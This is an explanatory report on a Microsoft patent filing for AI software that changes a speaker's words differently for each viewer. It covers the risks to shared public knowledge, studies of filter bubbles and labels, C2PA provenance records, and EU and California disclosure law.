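Chwe's account, applied to a speech, implies that each viewer hears certain words, knows that the others heard the same words, and knows that the others know this too. With personalised editing, viewers would still be sure of what they themselves had heard, but they could no longer infer from it what the others had heard.

Suppose 10,000 tenants watch their leader call for a rent strike, and each will withhold rent only if at least 6,000 do so in total. With an ordinary broadcast, all 10,000 hear the call and know that the others heard it too, so the strike can go ahead. Now suppose half the tenants have software that changes "strike" to "protest".

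If everybody knows how common the filter is, the 5,000 who heard "strike" can expect at most 5,000 strikers. That is too few, so they pay their rent. If the filter is secret, the same 5,000 stop paying because they expect 10,000 strikers, and their strike is too small to protect them. The secret filter does more harm because it leads people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

If only one tenant in ten used the filter, 9,000 would hear the call and the strike could still succeed. A filter that few people used, or that changed only unimportant words, would therefore do little damage of this kind. The example also leaves out what people tell each other afterwards. By the next morning, neighbours and newspapers would have filled in much of what the filter removed, though this may not go smoothly, as in Ben's argument with Ana.

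Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) that Chinese censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of officials but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A government that controlled software for altering live speech might therefore gain less from softening insults than from changing the announced time of a rally for half the viewers.

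### Broadcasts that already come in versions

Audiences have long received different versions of the same broadcast, and public life has survived. Foreign viewers get dubbing or subtitles. Regional stations replace part of a national programme with their own. In American baseball, the two teams often have separate commentators, who can make the same game sound quite different. Since 2022 the National Hockey League has digitally replaced the adverts around its rinks, so viewers in different places can see different ones. In 2023 Disney showed a live American football game as a cartoon, with *Toy Story* characters making the players' moves.

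Phones have divided audiences further. In an article by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2015), the marketing scholar David Godes said that with social media running alongside the Super Bowl, viewers were "all having very different experiences from each other". He thought this was wonderful for fans who could now talk to like-minded people during the game.

Most of these versions leave the speaker's words alone or make the change obvious.

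| Version | What differs | Does the speaker seem to say other words? | How viewers can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Written wording, often shortened | No | They can hear the original |
| Ordinary dubbing | Language and voice | Only in translation | The lips don't match |
| Regional feed | Local items or commentators | No | The presenters usually name the region or team |
| Virtual advertising | Adverts around the pitch or rink | No | Often they can't |
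| Proposed system, used on slang or insults | Chosen words in the same language | Yes | Perhaps they can't |

Virtual advertising comes closest to a hidden edit, but hockey fans lose little by not knowing which advert other viewers saw. The same technique has caused more trouble in news. During live coverage from Times Square on 31 December 1999, CBS News digitally placed a CBS logo over a sign belonging to its competitor NBC. Dan Rather, the programme's presenter, later called this a mistake. Viewers did not need to see the sign to understand the news, but they had expected to see what was actually there.

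Translation has already given different audiences different versions of a politician's words. In August 2012 the Egyptian president, Mohamed Morsi, criticised the Syrian government, Iran's ally, in a speech in Tehran. In the live Persian translation on Iranian state television, "Syria" became "Bahrain". Arabic speakers soon noticed, Bahrain protested, and the head of the broadcaster admitted an error.

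The Morsi case shows that IBTimes UK's worry is not entirely new, but ordinary translation is easier to check. Millions of people heard the same Persian version, anyone who knew both languages could compare it with the Arabic, and everyone listening knew that an interpreter had chosen the words. Ben's version of the debate might exist only on his phone, and he had no reason to compare it with anything because he heard the candidate's own voice in her own language.

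### What personalised feeds do to people

In 2011, the writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the effect of online services showing people more of what they already seem to like. Researchers have since run large experiments to test whether this divides people politically.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on an imitation of YouTube, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations for each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just seen.

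The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Among liberals, the liberal share of the videos they chose rose by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives it fell by 12. Nearly all the effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero, and the largest exception was a shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people who watched increasingly extreme videos did not change their minds more than people whose videos stayed equally extreme. Sessions in the main experiments lasted 23 minutes on average, so the results don't rule out effects that build up over years.

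A longer experiment on X found larger changes of opinion. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users to either a personalised or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the personalised feed made users of the chronological one 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The switch had no detectable effect on how much they disliked the other party. Switching the personalised feed off did not reverse the changes, partly because users kept following accounts they had found through it.

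In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to make feeds less divisive. They used a browser extension to change which posts 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, though it equals roughly two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the US. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

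Two other studies are less reassuring about personalisation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that also rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 tests with automated accounts, which collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Accounts that began with Republican videos then received systematically different political content from those that began with Democratic ones. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so this result is compatible with the small effects Liu and colleagues found in people.

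Personalised feeds clearly show people different things, and they can sometimes change political opinions, but the evidence that they make people much more hostile to each other is weak. The strongest version of the filter bubble worry, that a word filter would divide the public, therefore looks unlikely.

### Changing the item instead of the selection

These experiments changed which posts or videos people saw, but not their contents. Two people who watched the same video heard the same words, so they could argue about it the next day without first establishing what was in it. The researchers mostly measured opinions and feelings about political parties. Ana's and Ben's scores on those measures could be the same before and after the debate, even if the two couldn't agree on whether the candidate had said "lied".

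People choosing a video also get some warning of its slant. In a side experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants guessed a video's political leaning correctly from the recommendation page more often than chance. Viewers would get no such clue if a word were replaced in a familiar politician's voice.

In the YouTube experiments, moderates assigned a conservative first video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those assigned a liberal one, at least when the later recommendations were also slanted. But these were whole videos arguing for opposite sides, and changing one word in a speech would normally have less effect.

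Some words matter much more than others. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Tom Smith compared answers to two versions of a question in a large American survey. About a quarter of people said the government spent too little on "welfare", while more than 60% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". A filter that treated "welfare" as jargon and replaced it with the plainer phrase could make a candidate's plan to cut welfare sound much harsher. However, people may respond differently to a speech than to a survey question, and some may have had different programmes in mind when they heard the two phrases.

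Researchers could better test Microsoft's idea by showing pairs of people the same debate, with one important word changed for one of them, and then asking them to discuss it. They could measure how often the pairs noticed the difference, whom they blamed for it, and whether they believed a newspaper's accurate quotation afterwards. They could also warn half the pairs beforehand that the software might change some words, to see whether this helps people resolve the disagreement or just makes them doubt everything they heard.

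## Saving the original recording and telling viewers about edits

In the invented debate, Ben's phone changed "lied" to "misinformed". He could have settled his argument with Ana by replaying the candidate's original words. Microsoft's filing mentions an unaltered recording, the "ground truth", but Patentlyze found it in only one of the 20 claims, a dependent one.

### Where the saved original sits in the claims

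TechSpot links saving the original recording to the translation claim, but neither outlet quotes the claim's wording, so it is unclear whether TechSpot is right. If it is, the safeguard applies to translation, the edit that needs it least. A viewer who sees a Brazilian farmer speak fluent Danish can guess that software is involved, but Ben had no such clue.

If Microsoft won a patent with claim 1 as first worded, a rival that replaced words according to a viewer profile would infringe the patent whether or not it kept the original recording.

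Microsoft could still answer the examiner's rejection by moving the saved original into an independent claim. This might not help viewers, because the narrower patent would cover only systems that keep the original, and a competitor could avoid it by discarding the original. The change also might not persuade the examiner, since people have kept master recordings for about as long as they have edited recordings.

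In Microsoft's defence, it could save every original recording and mark every edit even if its patent claims mentioned neither. A granted claim to saving the original also wouldn't oblige Microsoft to save it. The safeguard's place in the filing is therefore weak evidence about any future product.

### Who would hold the recording

According to Sina, the device would store the original sound and picture. None of the news reports explains whether viewers could play the recording, how long the device would keep it, or whether anyone else could ask for it.

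Storing the original recording wouldn't be a serious obstacle. At 5 megabits a second, a reasonable rate for high-definition video, an hour takes up about 2.25 gigabytes. The software could instead keep the original of only the parts it changed. In the bridge example, the stretch from "um" to "gonna", with the smoothing on either side, lasts 1.1 seconds and would need about 0.7 megabytes. A button could then replay the official's real words at each edit.

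Ben might accept a recording saved on his phone, but Ana would have less reason to, because the same phone altered the debate. She would probably trust the broadcaster's archive more. Large stations and many parliaments keep archives, but there may be no other copy of a small town meeting streamed from a single camera. If that camera edited the speech before sending it, the original saved on the camera could be the only record of what the official said.

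### One clip, from Ben's phone to a stranger's

Ben's clip shows why a saved original might not prevent the confusion that Sina said people feared.

| Stage | What happens | Link to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's phone receives the debate | The app stores "lied" and prepares "misinformed" | Intact, with both versions on one phone |
| Ben watches | The phone plays the edited version | Intact, if the app lets him open the original |
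| Ben records his screen | The phone makes a new file from the edited picture and sound | Lost, because nothing in the new file points to the stored recording |
| Ben posts the clip | The platform compresses the file again and shows it to strangers | Still lost, though Ben could check his phone if somebody asked |
| A stranger downloads and reposts it | Ben's name disappears | Nobody knows whose phone to check |

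Ben's screen recording breaks the link before the clip reaches social media. If he used a share button in the app instead, the app could attach information about the edit, and the link would last at least until the upload.

So the fear is justified for clips, although the amount of harm depends on the event. Thousands of people would have heard the candidate say "lied", and a newspaper could find the broadcaster's recording within minutes. Someone misquoted at a residents' meeting would find it harder to prove what they had said.

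### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is meant to stay attached to the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Microsoft founded in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic. C2PA's records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

When a camera or program creates a file, it records facts such as the time and the device. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the protected content. It then signs the facts and the hash with a secret digital key. An organisation that has checked the key's owner issues a certificate linking the key to a name.

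An editing program that supports the standard keeps the earlier record and adds a new one that lists what it did. The standard has ready-made labels for common actions, including translation. The program computes a hash for the edited file and signs the result with its own key, which builds a history of signed steps.

Anyone who receives the file can then check it. Their software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted issuers. If someone changed the file after the last signature, the hashes won't match.

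For the mayoral debate, the broadcaster would sign its feed, and Ben's app would add a signed note that AI had replaced speech at a certain moment. Ana could open the clip and learn that the app had changed it. She could recover the word "lied" only if the record included it or linked to the saved original. The two safeguards complement each other, since the saved original doesn't travel with the clip and the record may not contain the missing word.

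A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it hadn't taken. A missing record shows even less, because most genuine video has none and a forger can leave it out.

### Live streams and social platforms

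This method is hard to apply to live video because a program can't compute the hash of an unfinished file. Version 2.3 of the standard, released around the start of 2026, therefore lets broadcasters sign a stream in short segments. A player can check each segment as it arrives and detect whether any are missing or out of order.

Personalised editing would require more signatures. A server that made a separate version for each of a million viewers, in two-second segments, would have to produce 500,000 signatures a second. It could sign far fewer if it grouped viewers with similar profiles. A phone that edited its own feed would need only one signature every two seconds, but somebody would have to keep the signing keys safe on millions of phones.

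Photographs and AI-made images were the first common uses, and signing live broadcasts is much newer. In 2023 Leica released a camera that signs its pictures, and Google's Pixel 10 phones do the same. OpenAI attaches records to the images and videos its models generate. Microsoft has attached them to images from its Bing Image Creator, and its subsidiary LinkedIn began showing them in 2024. The BBC's fact-checking team started publishing some material with Content Credentials the same year. In 2025 Sony introduced a professional camcorder that signs video.

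Many records are lost when a video is uploaded, because platforms usually compress it again and often discard the attached data. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. In a larger test reported the same month by Indicator, a publication about online deception, several platforms labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-made images and videos. Both tests used wholly artificial material, which should be easier to label than a real speech with one altered word.

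An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it may survive compression and even a screen recording. The signal can contain a number that software can use to find the full record in an online database. Ben's screen recording broke the link between his clip and its record, but a watermark would restore it as long as the platform looked for the watermark and the database still held the record.

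### What European law requires

TechSpot noted that Microsoft's first claim doesn't state whether the software would tell users which edits it made or why. In some places, the law would partly determine what users are told.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for the company that supplies an AI system, the "provider", and the organisation that uses it, the "deployer". The provider must mark artificial or manipulated sound, images and video in a form that software can detect. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, but Microsoft would get no extra time for a system launched now.

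The marking duty doesn't apply to systems that assist with "standard editing" or don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. Removing an "um" from a lecture probably qualifies for this exception, but replacing a minister's unemployment figure doesn't, because it changes the meaning. Whether translation qualifies is less clear. A good translation keeps the meaning, but the system would generate a new voice track and new lip movements, so the safer reading is that Microsoft would have to mark it.

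The deployer's duty applies to deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer must clearly tell viewers that the content is artificial or manipulated, no later than when they first see it. A broadcaster that replaced a fact in a minister's speech, using the minister's own voice, would plainly have to do so. A translation in which the minister appears to speak perfect Danish would probably need a notice too. It would be hard to argue that removing an "um" turns a lecture into a deepfake, although the definition sets no minimum length for the altered part.

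In evidently artistic or satirical works, the notice can be placed where it doesn't spoil the work, which would help a comedy programme but not a news broadcast. In December 2025 a first draft of the European Commission's code of practice suggested that live deepfakes should open with a notice and, where feasible, show a symbol throughout.

The Act leaves a gap for viewer profiles because somebody who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. If Ben switched on the filter at home, he would have no duty under Article 50 to tell anyone about the edits, and probably none when he posted the clip for his friends. Microsoft's machine-readable mark would then be the only warning the Act guaranteed, and it would help strangers only if a platform read it and showed them a label.

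### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are open to the public in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and sound that their systems create. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and the time of creation or alteration, as far as technically feasible and reasonable.

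The company must also offer users a visible label, but they can decline it. It must provide a free tool that anyone can use to check whether its system made or altered a file. Ana could upload Ben's clip to Microsoft's website, and if the hidden disclosure had survived the screen recording, she would learn that AI had altered the video.

Unlike the European law, the Act has no exception for small edits. But it requires the hidden disclosure in content that a system "created", and a company could argue that a system doesn't create a real speech by adding a few new frames to it. The table gives the most likely reading of both laws for a system that Microsoft supplied and a broadcaster used.

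| Edit | EU: must Microsoft mark it? | EU: must the broadcaster tell viewers? | California: must Microsoft add a hidden disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Um" removed | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain, since the only new material is the smoothing |
| Sentence translated, lips redrawn | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Fact replaced in the speaker's voice | Yes | Yes | Probably, since the system creates the new words and lips |

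California's law exempts services that show only television, films or streaming programmes not made by users. A station's own app might therefore be exempt, but a meeting tool such as Teams could not use this exemption.

From 1 January 2027, California will also require large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines to check uploads for provenance data in widely used formats and tell users when it reliably shows that AI generated or "substantially altered" the content. They may not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. These rules directly address the failures that *The Washington Post* and Indicator found. But they won't restore provenance data already lost when Ben made his screen recording, and a platform could decide that one changed word was not a substantial alteration.

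### Whether labels change what people believe

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels described how the image was made, while others warned that it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim that came with the image. But labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

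Video of a person speaking may be harder to counter. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 673 people in total, for *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were first warned that this particular video was fake. The warning reduced the confession's influence, but it still affected many people's judgments of guilt, including those of people who believed the warning. Viewers told that AI had altered a minister's speech might likewise still remember the wrong number.

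Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Labeling a headline AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. People seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article with no human involved. A general "edited with AI" label on a speech could cause a similar misunderstanding.

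Full provenance records had mixed results in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, some of whom worked at Adobe. In the study, 595 people in the US and Britain viewed a mock social media feed with records attached to some of the images and videos. The records often led people to doubt deceptive items, especially when they showed that an item combined several sources. But some people stopped believing honest items when the records were incomplete or invalid. Live streams could have this problem often, since a poor connection may keep the player from receiving a segment or its signature.

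None of these studies tested a real speech with one changed word, where a label for the whole video would be particularly unhelpful. If software removed five "ums" from an hour-long speech and changed one number, a single "edited with AI" notice would cover all six edits. Viewers might distrust the entire speech or learn to ignore the notice. Microsoft's own researchers warned of a related problem in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), that someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine picture so that platforms would label it as AI-made.

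A more precise notice seems feasible, because the software has to identify each word it changes. It could show a caption at the moment of the edit, such as "Original: 4%", and let viewers tap it to hear the minister's original words. For a removed "um", it could list the edit in a menu instead. The caption would also appear in screen recordings, so people who saw the clip on social media would see the original figure unless somebody had cropped it out.
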